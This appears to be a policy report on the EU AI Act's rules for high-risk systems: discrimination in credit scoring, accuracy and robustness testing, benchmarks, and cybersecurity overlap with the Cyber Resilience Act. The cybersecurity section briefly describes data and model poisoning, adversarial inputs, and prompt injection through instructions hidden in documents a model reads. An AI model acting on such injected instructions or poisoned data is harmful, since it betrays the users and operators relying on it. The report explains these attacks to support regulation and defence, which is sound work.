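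Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows it only in a few listed situations. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A bank can justify such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues explain that if a less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim, the bank has to use it.

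The EU equality directives cover fewer grounds of discrimination in lending than in employment. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. If groups A and B were age groups, the bank's applicants would have to rely on national law or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

EU law also sets no fixed point at which a gap becomes a "particular disadvantage". In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about protection against dismissal, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a requirement of two years' employment. At first sight, the Court of Justice did not think the gap between the sexes was large enough to count as considerable. In the original loan example, 85 per cent of good payers in group A and 93.3 per cent in group B get a loan, which is almost the same gap. But if a court compared all applicants, the figures would be 76 and 88 per cent, a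 12-point gap. A judge would therefore have to choose a measure before deciding whether the gap was large enough, and the Court has not used statistics consistently.

Equality law is more definite about some of the remedies in the table. The Court has held that an employer can't restore equality by withdrawing a benefit from the favoured group, and must extend it to the others. By that reasoning, scoring group B less accurately would be a very poor remedy. Separate cut-offs by ethnicity or sex are legally risky even when they help the disadvantaged group, because the bank would be using the protected characteristic directly. In its cases on employment quotas, the Court accepted flexible preferences but rejected automatic ones. Better data, or removing a variable that mostly reveals ethnicity, would be safer.

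An applicant who produces enough evidence to suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the bank. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that face-recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with research on such software, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated. Most applicants will struggle to produce enough evidence against a credit scorer, because they see only their own refusal. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) guides national equality bodies on their powers under the Act and the technical documentation they can examine, including its performance measures and data requirements.

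### Training data the provider cannot inspect

Many providers now build on a model that another company trained. Suppose the scorer uses a purchased language model to read bank statements and categorize an applicant's spending. The scorer's provider has never seen the text the model was trained on, so it can't tell whether that text was representative or free of errors.

It is unclear how much of Article 10 applies to that text. The article covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models". For systems developed without such techniques, the Act applies the data requirements only to the testing data. A provider that only sends instructions to a finished model could argue that it trained nothing. An authority could answer that the system depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. The authority's reading fits the purpose of Article 10 better, but would give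 the provider a duty it can't fulfil without its supplier. Article 25 requires the supplier to agree with the provider in writing on information and access. Commission guidelines could answer whether Article 10 covers such a provider, because the question is about what the words mean.

In the meantime, the provider can learn a lot without access to the model's inner workings. Meding notes that some methods, such as changing the input data or adjusting the output, do not require this access. The provider could run the same bank statement under different names and see whether the categories change. This would reveal an effect of names, but might miss an effect of regular transfers abroad or donations to a mosque.

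A good result is also less convincing if the test material was in the model's training data. The dataset draft has a clause on keeping test data independent, but that independence is hard to verify when the training data are secret. It would be safer to test with private statements written after the supplier finished training the model.

Generated text is harder to test for bias than categories. If the model summarizes each applicant for a loan officer, bias may appear as a more doubtful tone, and there is no correct answer to compare the summary with. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that software can mark as passed or failed. For generated text, it reduces qualities such as tone and hedging to proxies that a program can measure. The tests can then run automatically on every new version, but someone first has to decide that those proxies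 capture the unfairness that matters.

### Whether a documented choice is enough

A provider might reply that, since no measure is right for every system, the law can require only a reasoned choice and a record of it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for common technical protocols in AI governance, similarly proposes that developers report at least one overall fairness measure and one for subgroups, and document why they chose them, what proxies they used and any known limitations.

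The reply is right about the choice of measure. The bank cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates, and Article 10 prescribes neither, so an authority could hardly fault it just for choosing equal precision. A written record also gives the authority, an equality body or a court something definite to challenge.

But a bank can choose a measure because the results look flattering, then write good reasons for the choice. Article 9(8) requires metrics to be defined in advance, which helps if the record shows when the bank chose them. The bank should also report the measures it rejected. In the loan example, the file would then include the figures of 15 and 6.7 per cent beside the claim of equal precision.

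The reply also treats the scorer's overall quality as fixed. If better data raised precision from 50 to 75 per cent in both groups, and the scorer still caught 60 per cent of defaulters, the same formula shows that the share of good payers refused would fall to 5 per cent in group A and 2.2 per cent in group B. Group A's good payers would still be 2.25 times as likely to be refused, because the base rates have not changed, but 80 fewer of them would be refused a loan.

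If such data were available at a reasonable cost, an authority should not accept a defence of the old scorer, however well written. Article 10 requires the bank's supplier to identify and address shortcomings in the data, and equality law requires a less discriminatory method where one would serve the same aim. The supplier therefore has to record how it tried to reduce the errors and how it chose to distribute those that remained.

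## Accuracy and robustness: from "appropriate" to a number

Better data can reduce a system's errors but will rarely remove them all. Article 15 of the Act deals with the errors that remain and with what happens when conditions change. Apart from its rules on deliberate attacks, it has four paragraphs:

- Article 15(1): the system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently in both respects throughout its life.
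- Article 15(2): the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
- Article 15(3): the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions.
- Article 15(4): the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through a backup. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

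*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices a provider has to make to turn "appropriate" into a number: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most, even if the engineers think of it as purely technical.

### Accuracy and robustness in a mole checker

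Suppose a company sells software that flags possible melanomas in photos of moles. In data science, the software's accuracy is the share of photos it classifies correctly. The Act uses the word more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission told the standards bodies that accuracy means the system's capability to perform its task, and not to confuse it with the statistic.

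The mole checker shows why the difference matters. The company tests it on 1,000 photos from a hospital clinic, 100 of which show melanomas. The software misses 10 melanomas and wrongly flags 40 harmless moles. The table compares these results with those at a family doctor's surgery, where melanomas are much rarer, assuming the software makes each kind of mistake at the same rate there. The figures are invented.

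| | Hospital clinic | Doctor's surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas among 1,000 photos | 100 | 10 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 40 | 44 |
| Accuracy (all answers that are correct) | 95% | 95.5% |
| Recall (melanomas caught) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (flags that are correct) | 69% | 17% |
| Accuracy of a program that calls every mole harmless | 90% | 99% |

At the surgery, the software's accuracy is slightly higher, but five out of six of its flags are false alarms. A program that never finds a melanoma would be even more accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a real skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

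A system is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system should withstand. The company might allow recall to fall by at most three percentage points when a photo is slightly out of focus. If blur cuts recall from 90 to 70 per cent, the software is accurate on sharp photos but not robust to blur. The program that calls every mole harmless is robust to blur, because blur never changes its answer, so a robustness test is meaningful only alongside an accuracy test.

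### What the draft standards contain

Accuracy and robustness are now separate standards projects. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 of the trustworthiness framework (EN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (EN 18229-5). Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither entry lists a draft text. Earlier that year the two subjects shared the number prEN 18229-2, and DIN still titles that draft "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency. According to StandICT.eu, Part 4 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector.

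The most detailed text available is prEN 18281, on computer vision, which CEN sent out for enquiry in March 2026. It defines about 40 metrics and matches them to tasks such as finding objects in a picture or following them through a video. CEN rejects a single universal metric because the right one depends on what counts as success.

Some of its rules would help with the mole checker. When one kind of case greatly outnumbers another, users must correct for the imbalance, for instance by using balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the success rates for melanomas and harmless moles. At the surgery, the program that calls everything harmless would score 50 per cent on this measure, and the mole checker about 93 per cent.

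The draft is less firm about test data. In the overview, CEN writes that the data "should" be representative of real operating conditions, and in a standard "should" marks a recommendation. However, a later clause contains requirements on test resources.

Some metrics also depend on a setting the tester chooses. To judge whether software has found a pedestrian, a tester compares the box the software drew with the correct box, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The typical cut-off for a hit is 0.5. A box that scores 0.6 is a hit at that cut-off but a miss at 0.7, so the same software can get different results on the same pictures.

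None of the drafts published so far sets a minimum value for accuracy or robustness. prEN 18281 covers how to measure performance and includes informative material on the typical range of results for a task, but that range is not a legal minimum. CEN also describes the metrics as "point-in-time measurements" that do not guarantee stable performance in every setting, so a good result on the day of sale does not establish the consistency that Article 15(1) requires.

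### Why a general standard can hardly set a minimum

The useless program at the surgery would meet a minimum accuracy of 97 per cent, but the mole checker would not. A program that flags every mole would meet a minimum recall of 90 per cent. Setting limits for both missed melanomas and false alarms would exclude the useless program and the one that flags every mole, but the right limits depend on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system replacing dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supports family doctors might not need to perform as well. Even comparing software with people requires choosing between the average dermatologist and the best one.

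Narrower standards could be more specific. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for shared principles and terms, separate standards for each domain, and a public repository of test methods that providers can add to. They argue that the Commission's own request supports this, because it asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to the system's purpose. The Joint Research Centre instead wanted a small number of general requirements that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

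They are probably right about this. A standard for skin cancer software could name the cameras to test and the smallest acceptable number of melanomas in the test set. It might also set a minimum recall, if doctors and patients agreed on one. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will settle such choices, and JTC 21, which has not finished the general standards, would have to write a great many specific ones. A repository that providers contribute to would also need an editor willing to reject methods that only make a product look good.

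### Fifty errors in a thousand photos

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate. If the true rate is p and the n photos are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k errors is:

P(k errors) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A 95 per cent interval contains the error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For the mole checker, which made 50 errors in 1,000 photos, the upper end is the rate at which a test would produce 50 or fewer errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would produce 50 or more just as rarely. Suppose also that 50 of the photos show patients with dark skin, and the software got two of them wrong.

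| Part of the test | Errors | Error rate found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 photos | 50 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| The 100 melanomas | 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| The 50 photos of patients with dark skin | 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |

The software's error rate for patients with dark skin could be almost three times the average or close to zero, although the measured rate of 4 per cent is slightly lower than for everyone else. If the company tested 1,000 photos of patients with dark skin and again found 4 per cent errors, the interval would narrow to about 2.9 to 5.4 per cent.

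Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends to use it. A company could report both the 5 per cent and the 4 per cent as "accuracy tested", and an inspector with a checklist could tick both items. The second result gives almost no reassurance, but the inspector could tell this only from the number of photos.

The interval also affects whether the system passes. Suppose the company had decided in advance to accept at most 6 per cent errors. The 5 per cent it found is below that limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limit, the company would need to find the same error rate on more than 2,000 photos. Since Article 9(8) requires thresholds in advance, it should decide before the test whether the estimate or the upper end has to be below 6 per cent.

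Even these intervals are too narrow if the photos are not independent. If 1,000 photos come from 250 patients, the software may make the same mistake on every photo of one person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that splitting the data by patient can give a better idea of performance on new patients. Otherwise, one person's moles might appear in both the training data and the test data.

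### Another hospital, another camera

The interval applies only to patients and photos like those in the test. If a second hospital buys the software and half of its patients have dark skin, the overall error rate will depend heavily on the group with only 50 test photos. Assuming the software performs on each group as it did in the test, that rate could be from about 3 to 9 per cent. This range does not include the uncertainty about the other patients.

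If the second hospital also uses a camera that was not in the test, the company has no interval for that hospital. The colours might be warmer or the images less sharp, and the company cannot tell from the old photos whether this affects accuracy. Another 10,000 photos from the first camera would make the first hospital's figure very precise but would not provide one for the second. A few hundred of the second hospital's own photos, with confirmed diagnoses, would be more informative.

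Tamponi and colleagues describe a test of this kind on software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then compared how well it separated positive from negative images in other X-rays from the same hospital and in a collection from the United States. But the positive images from China showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with it, as well as other lung problems. A fall in performance could therefore come from the different patients and equipment or from the different definition of a positive case.

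Article 15(4) also covers faults the provider can anticipate, such as a dirty lens. The mole checker could reject a photo that is too dark and ask for another. This is a sensible safeguard, but the company should count rejected photos in its results. Otherwise it could raise its reported accuracy just by refusing the difficult cases.

### Systems that keep learning

If the mole checker updates itself from patient records, it can create a feedback loop like the one in the lending example. Doctors take tissue samples mainly from the moles it flags. If the clinic records every unflagged mole as harmless, the 10 missed melanomas enter the next training set with the wrong label.

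The same records would make it look 96 per cent accurate instead of 95, because only the 40 false alarms among its 50 errors would be visible. A provider can limit this feedback loop by having dermatologists examine a random sample of unflagged moles and by testing every update on a fixed set of confirmed cases. Guidance can easily require both measures, but how many unflagged moles to check depends on how rare melanoma is and how much delay and inconvenience the clinic will accept.

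### Turning the Act into benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, so that different people can test different systems in the same way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that it was uncertain whether the benchmarks Article 15(2) calls for were in development. Researchers had already tried to build their own benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

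Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made the first comprehensive attempt in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translating the Act's principles into technical requirements, linking these to existing benchmarks and testing 12 models. One robustness test uses pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ by a small edit, which often reverses the right answer. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite had about 27 benchmarks and none of the models met all the requirements. Those models are now old, but the problems with the tests are still relevant. Guldimann and colleagues found many of the benchmarks outside general capabilities simplistic and brittle, and warned that the suite was not official compliance software.

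The French bank BNP Paribas now uses a tool built on the same list of requirements. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a dashboard that lets staff who don't write code run the benchmarks and see the answers behind each score. It gives benchmark scores for 12 of the 18 requirements. The other six include explainability, which has no agreed technical definition. Ten participants, mostly research staff, found facts about a test in 30 seconds on average with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. This shows that the dashboard makes results easier to read, but not that it leads to better decisions.

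VERA sorts scores into three bands, with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues describe the cut-offs as policy choices, not properties of the Act. A band can mean little when the score rests on few responses. In one case they describe, a model scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and a reviewer who asked why learned that the score was based on ten responses. If five passed and five failed, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, which spans all three bands. VERA calculates intervals, and a reviewer should look at them before the band.

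Its overall "Trust Factor" can also hide a low robustness score, because robustness counts for only 20 per cent of it. Cyber resilience, toxicity and privacy make up the rest. A model with 0.20 for robustness and 0.90 for everything else would get 76 out of 100, which is in the top band. The dashboard lists failed requirements first, so a careful reviewer would still notice the low score, but a manager who sees only the total might not.

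Popular benchmarks cover the Act's concerns unevenly. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the categories of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and checked the results against 597 expert-labelled questions. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category.

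Both figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. In one large set of exam questions, any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a false statement, even if the model just didn't know. About 36,000 questions concerned reliability, but Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark in the collection that systematically tested whether a model gives the same answer at a later time or after a small change in the input. Such tests exist, including the edited questions in COMPL-AI, but a provider that wants evidence of robustness has to look beyond the best-known benchmarks to find them.

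### One question in five wordings

Suppose a system built on a language model reads descriptions of emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. On a benchmark of 1,000 descriptions, each worded one way, it gets 90 per cent right. The provider then writes each description in five ways.

The original benchmark would give the same 90 per cent in two different situations. In the first, the system always fails on the same 100 descriptions, whatever the wording. It would get the other 90 per cent right in all five versions, and the provider could study the 100 failures to find out what they have in common. In the second, each wording has an independent 10 per cent chance of failure. Only 59 per cent of the descriptions would come out right in all five versions (0.9 to the fifth power), and a caller's place in the queue would depend partly on luck.

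Testing several wordings would reveal the problem, but the provider still has to choose which wordings to test. Tidy paraphrases would show little about how the system handles callers who panic or speak a second language. The provider should also repeat identical descriptions, because a language model that samples words partly at random can give different answers to the same input. It should test the whole system, since the model's instructions and the earlier parts of a call can change the result.

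A general benchmark is still an easy way to compare two models or to notice that an update has made a model worse. A poor score can be enough to rule a model out, but a good score is weaker evidence because the provider's own callers may differ from the benchmark in ways that cause errors.

### What a declared figure is good for

A provider could accept these limits and still defend the Act's approach, because Article 15(3) makes it put in writing a figure that customers can compare with a competitor's and authorities can check later. Suppose the mole checker's instructions give an error rate of 5 per cent, and a hospital finds 90 errors in 1,000 photos. The hospital's interval runs from roughly 7 to 11 per cent, which does not overlap with the interval from the company's own test. The hospital therefore has good grounds to demand an explanation, whereas without a declared figure it could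 only complain that the product seemed poor.

This is a strong defence, and it does not require anyone to agree on a minimum. But it works only if the company also declares its test conditions, because otherwise the company can blame the hospital's camera for lower accuracy. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions to include known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy.

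Comparison is harder because providers can pick a flattering metric for accuracy just as they can for fairness. The company could truthfully advertise that its system is 95 per cent accurate, that it catches 90 per cent of melanomas, or that 69 per cent of its flags are correct. Part 4 of the framework could fix much of this without setting a threshold, by requiring every provider of a system that flags cases to report missed cases and false alarms separately, with the number of cases tested and an interval for each.

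A company can also truthfully declare a level of accuracy that is too low. If the company declared that its software missed 30 per cent of melanomas, it would comply with Article 15(3), but an authority could still find that level of accuracy inappropriate under Article 15(1).

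## Cybersecurity: when meeting one law counts as meeting another

Article 15(5) of the Act requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's defences must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". If the system meets another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, it can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Providers have no such shortcut for accuracy or human oversight.

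### The attacks that Article 15(5) names

The provider must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem. For an exam-scoring system, they might look like this:

- Data poisoning: someone slips wrongly marked scripts into the training data, and the scorer learns to reward the wrong things.
- Model poisoning: the provider builds the scorer on a ready-made language model that someone has tampered with.
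- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: a pupil adds text that a teacher would ignore but that raises the score.
- Confidentiality attacks: an outsider uses the scorer's answers to work out whether a particular pupil's essay was in the training data.
- Model flaws: the scorer overrates very long scripts, and pupils find out.

"Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out defences its system does not need. For example, a scorer trained once on a closed archive is less vulnerable to poisoned data than one that keeps learning from uploaded scripts. The requirement also covers ordinary break-ins, because an intruder who changes the marks through an unpatched server has altered the output without touching the model.

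### The conditions for the shortcut

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Omnibus added Article 42(3) to the AI Act to refer to the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union say they wanted to make Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, an existing rule, more visible without changing how the two laws interact.

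Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, an online copy of the law, gives the wording of Article 12. A provider has to go through four steps:

1. Scope: the system must be both high-risk under the AI Act and a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. The product: it must meet Part I of Annex I. As Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) sets out, this includes having no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale and secure default settings.
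3. The company's processes: they must meet Part II, on handling vulnerabilities that come to light later.
4. The declaration: the EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act must demonstrate that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires.

The condition on the declaration is the hardest to interpret. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the shortcut applies only "in so far as" the declaration, or part of it, demonstrates that the system achieves the requirements. But a declaration is normally a short signed statement, so it can't demonstrate much by itself. A valid declaration is probably not enough, because this condition would then add nothing to the two before it. It is probably safer to mention Article 15 in the declaration and to cover each relevant attack in the technical file behind it. If the exam scorer's file covers passwords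 and updates but not poisoned data, the shortcut should not apply to poisoned data.

Official guidance could settle this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* that the Commission would prepare guidance on the two laws and had set up a group of experts and national authorities to work on it.

The shortcut doesn't usually change who checks the system. Under the recitals on EUR-Lex, the AI Act's conformity assessment covers both laws, so the exam scorer's provider can assess the system's cybersecurity itself. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. Firewalls, for example, always need an outside assessment. If a high-risk system belonged to such a class, its provider could not use self-assessment under the AI Act instead.

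The AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply on 11 December. A provider that launches a system in those nine days will probably have to show compliance with Article 15 directly, though it can use the same evidence.

### Systems that cannot use it

Several kinds of high-risk system fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act:

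- Medical devices and laboratory tests: these have their own EU regulations. The mole checker, for instance, can't use the shortcut.
- Vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment: this exclusion matters less, because most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly.
- Some online services: Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of the Commission's answers, reports that standalone cloud software is not in itself a covered product.
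- Systems for the provider's own use: the Cyber Resilience Act covers products supplied on the market, so a bank that builds a credit scorer only for itself is probably outside, although it is a provider under the AI Act.

The rule on online services can treat two products differently even if they run on the same model. Suppose schools install a program that scores exams by sending the scripts to the provider's server. The server counts as "remote data processing" and is part of the product, because the program can't score anything without it. A competitor that offers the same scoring through a website may well be outside the law. It still has to comply with Article 15(5), but it has to prove this some other way.

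### Whether general security duties reach attacks on AI

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to be misled by certain inputs fits that definition. Under the recitals, manufacturers of high-risk AI should also consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights in their security risk assessment. The general duties therefore cover attacks on AI but give providers little help in dealing with them.

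The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities shows the difficulty. A developer can usually repair a faulty line of code and check that the repair worked, but a provider that retrains a model to resist one misleading input can't be sure that it will resist the next. If every such weakness counted, hardly any AI system could go on sale. The law avoids this by defining an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". An input that a pupil could use in an exam should therefore count, but one that misleads the scorer only in a laboratory might not.

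The risk assessment has to cover design and development too, and data poisoning often happens before there is a product to sell. A provider therefore cannot ignore the computers on which it trains its model, even though Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build and release software, are not remote data processing.

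The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open term "cybersecurity". It does for updates and default settings. For the overall level of protection, however, its Annex I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", so the provider must still judge what is appropriate, as under the AI Act.

### What the draft standard prEN 18282 adds

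The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, which CEN sent out for enquiry in May 2026, is much more specific about attacks on AI. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), the draft has separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for it.

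To deal with poisoned exam scripts, for example, a provider might restrict who can add scripts (prevent), look for marks that don't fit (detect), withdraw the affected version (respond) and retrain from a clean copy (resolve). It could also have teachers re-mark a sample to limit the harm from any poisoning it missed (control).

The draft also has clauses on testing, including one on how much the tester should assume an attacker knows. A defence that stops an uninformed attacker may not stop one who knows how it works. Another subclause covers acceptance criteria, and CEN promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But the provider must also decide which risks to accept, and it can use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable and justify that choice in its documentation. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard and end up with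 quite different levels of protection.

The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity. It therefore complements the Cyber Resilience Act rather well, since the Act is strongest on ordinary software security and the draft is strongest on attacks against the model. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for specifications covering every element of Article 15(5). If the final standard leaves ordinary break-ins to other documents, its Annex ZA will have to include that exclusion, and the presumption of conformity will be narrower than the Article.

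iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a catalogue entry, marks the draft as not harmonised under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC still have to finish it, and the Commission has to cite it, before a provider can rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

### The ETSI standard

A provider that wants a finished document can already use EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it in December 2025, and it is free to download. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and many of its provisions are practical. For instance, developers must record where public training data came from and should note the date they obtained each item, so that they can check later whether a reported poisoning attack affected them.

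It covers more parties than prEN 18282, including the organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the users. For an exam scorer, the provider would have to warn the exam board, which would have to warn its schools.

EN 304 223 is a European standard, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its standardisation request only to CEN and CENELEC, which must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate". In the standard, ETSI lists the Act only as background reading and includes no annex mapping the standard's provisions to the Act's requirements. EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A supplier can truthfully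 advertise that it follows a European standard on AI security, and a buyer could easily take this to mean that it complies with the Act.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Law; most rules apply from 11 December 2027 | Draft | Published |
| Main subject | Security of connected products | Attacks specific to AI | Baseline security for AI, from design to disposal |
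| Effect under Article 15 | System counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if all conditions are met | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it | None, but useful as evidence |

### Why a list of defences ages

The list in Article 15(5) of the Act, adopted in 2024, is already dated. It does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that conflict with its intended use, sometimes by placing them in a document the model will read. CEN's 2026 draft defines two forms of prompt injection and has a subclause on threats to generative models. A lawyer could fit prompt injection under "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but a provider that treats the Act's five items as a checklist might not test for it.

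Standards are slow partly by design. The European Commission told the drafters to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as consolidated knowledge that people accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. This keeps out untested ideas, but also defences against the newest attacks. By the time the requirements apply to Annex III systems, the text that went to enquiry in May 2026 will be 19 months old.

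Attackers also respond to defences. If the exam scorer's filter stops 98 per cent of attempts to mislead it, somebody who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure. A test with a fixed set of old attacks measures how well the filter handles those attacks, and the result becomes less informative once people know what the filter looks for.

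Ordinary software has a related problem, because in 2026 AI has been finding flaws faster than developers fix them. If a provider learns of 50 flaws a month in its product and the components it uses, and can fix 30, it will have 240 unfixed flaws after a year, even if it has an excellent written procedure for handling vulnerabilities. A product with no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it is assessed may have several by the time it is sold, so the provider needs to check again shortly before release.

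CEN states that its measures can't guarantee protection against every attack. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation applies controls, and that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

### The case for a fixed baseline

A fixed list still helps, because many attackers do not need a new method while old weaknesses remain open. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act*, a journal article, describes connected devices in the EU as having widespread and often unpatched vulnerabilities. EU legislators consider prompt installation of security updates one of the most important things users can do to protect themselves. A rule that requires updates will still be useful in five years, even if nobody can predict what the updates will fix.

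Some simple measures also help against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. ETSI gives the example of limiting how often outsiders can query a model. If the exam scorer's provider allowed five attempts instead of 100, the chance of at least one success in the earlier example would fall from 87 to about 10 per cent, even with the same filter. Access controls and a clean backup copy of the model also help, whatever the attack.

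A baseline works best for measures like these, which an inspector can verify and which don't depend on recognising a particular attack. Defences that must recognise an attack need regular testing by people trying to defeat them. Guidance can require these tests at fixed intervals and after every major update. ETSI already recommends treating a major update as a new version and retesting its security.

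### Deemed compliance in law and in fact

When a system meets all the conditions, the law "deems" it to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This appears to be stronger than a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To challenge deemed compliance, an authority would probably have to show that the system failed one of the conditions, for instance because the exam scorer's risk assessment ignored poisoned data.

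This protection covers only cybersecurity. The provider must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements in full, and the same weakness can be a matter of either cybersecurity or robustness. Suppose an odd phrase raises a pupil's score. A pupil who uses it deliberately is exploiting a security weakness, but if a pupil writes it by chance, the higher score is a robustness failure, for which the provider would still be responsible.

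Even if a high-risk system is deemed compliant, a market surveillance authority that finds it to be a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require measures to remove that risk, under Article 82 of the 2024 text. If pupils found a reliable way to mislead the scorer two months after its launch, the declaration of conformity would not justify continuing to use the scorer's marks.

An exam board choosing a scorer therefore needs more than the declaration. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested. The board should also ask which attacks the testers tried, whether they knew how the defences worked, and how long ago they ran the tests.

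## Official checklists: Spain's guides, EU templates and the evidence on compulsory checklists

A provider that has read the Act, the draft guidelines and the available standards still has to decide what to do first and how to track it. Official checklists break the requirements into items that a provider can mark as done or not done. Spain has published a detailed set, and the Commission is preparing forms for the whole EU. Both are too new to show results, so the best evidence on compulsory checklists comes from operating theatres and New York City's rules on hiring software.

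The approach is older than the Act. In July 2020 an expert group advising the Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire that organisations used to assess themselves on seven subjects, from human oversight to accountability. Several of its questions, such as whether users can stop the system safely and whether they might rely on it too much, have counterparts in Article 14.

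### The Spanish guides

AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, based its guides on a regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies worked through the Act's requirements for their own high-risk systems with official help. AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025) lists two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones and a manual for a set of Excel checklists. The guides are dated 10 December 2025, and Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, announced them the next day, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025).

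The guides are not binding. AESIA offers them as practical recommendations until harmonised standards are available. But it expects the Commission's working group to use them as a basis for the European guidelines, so they could have influence well beyond Spain.

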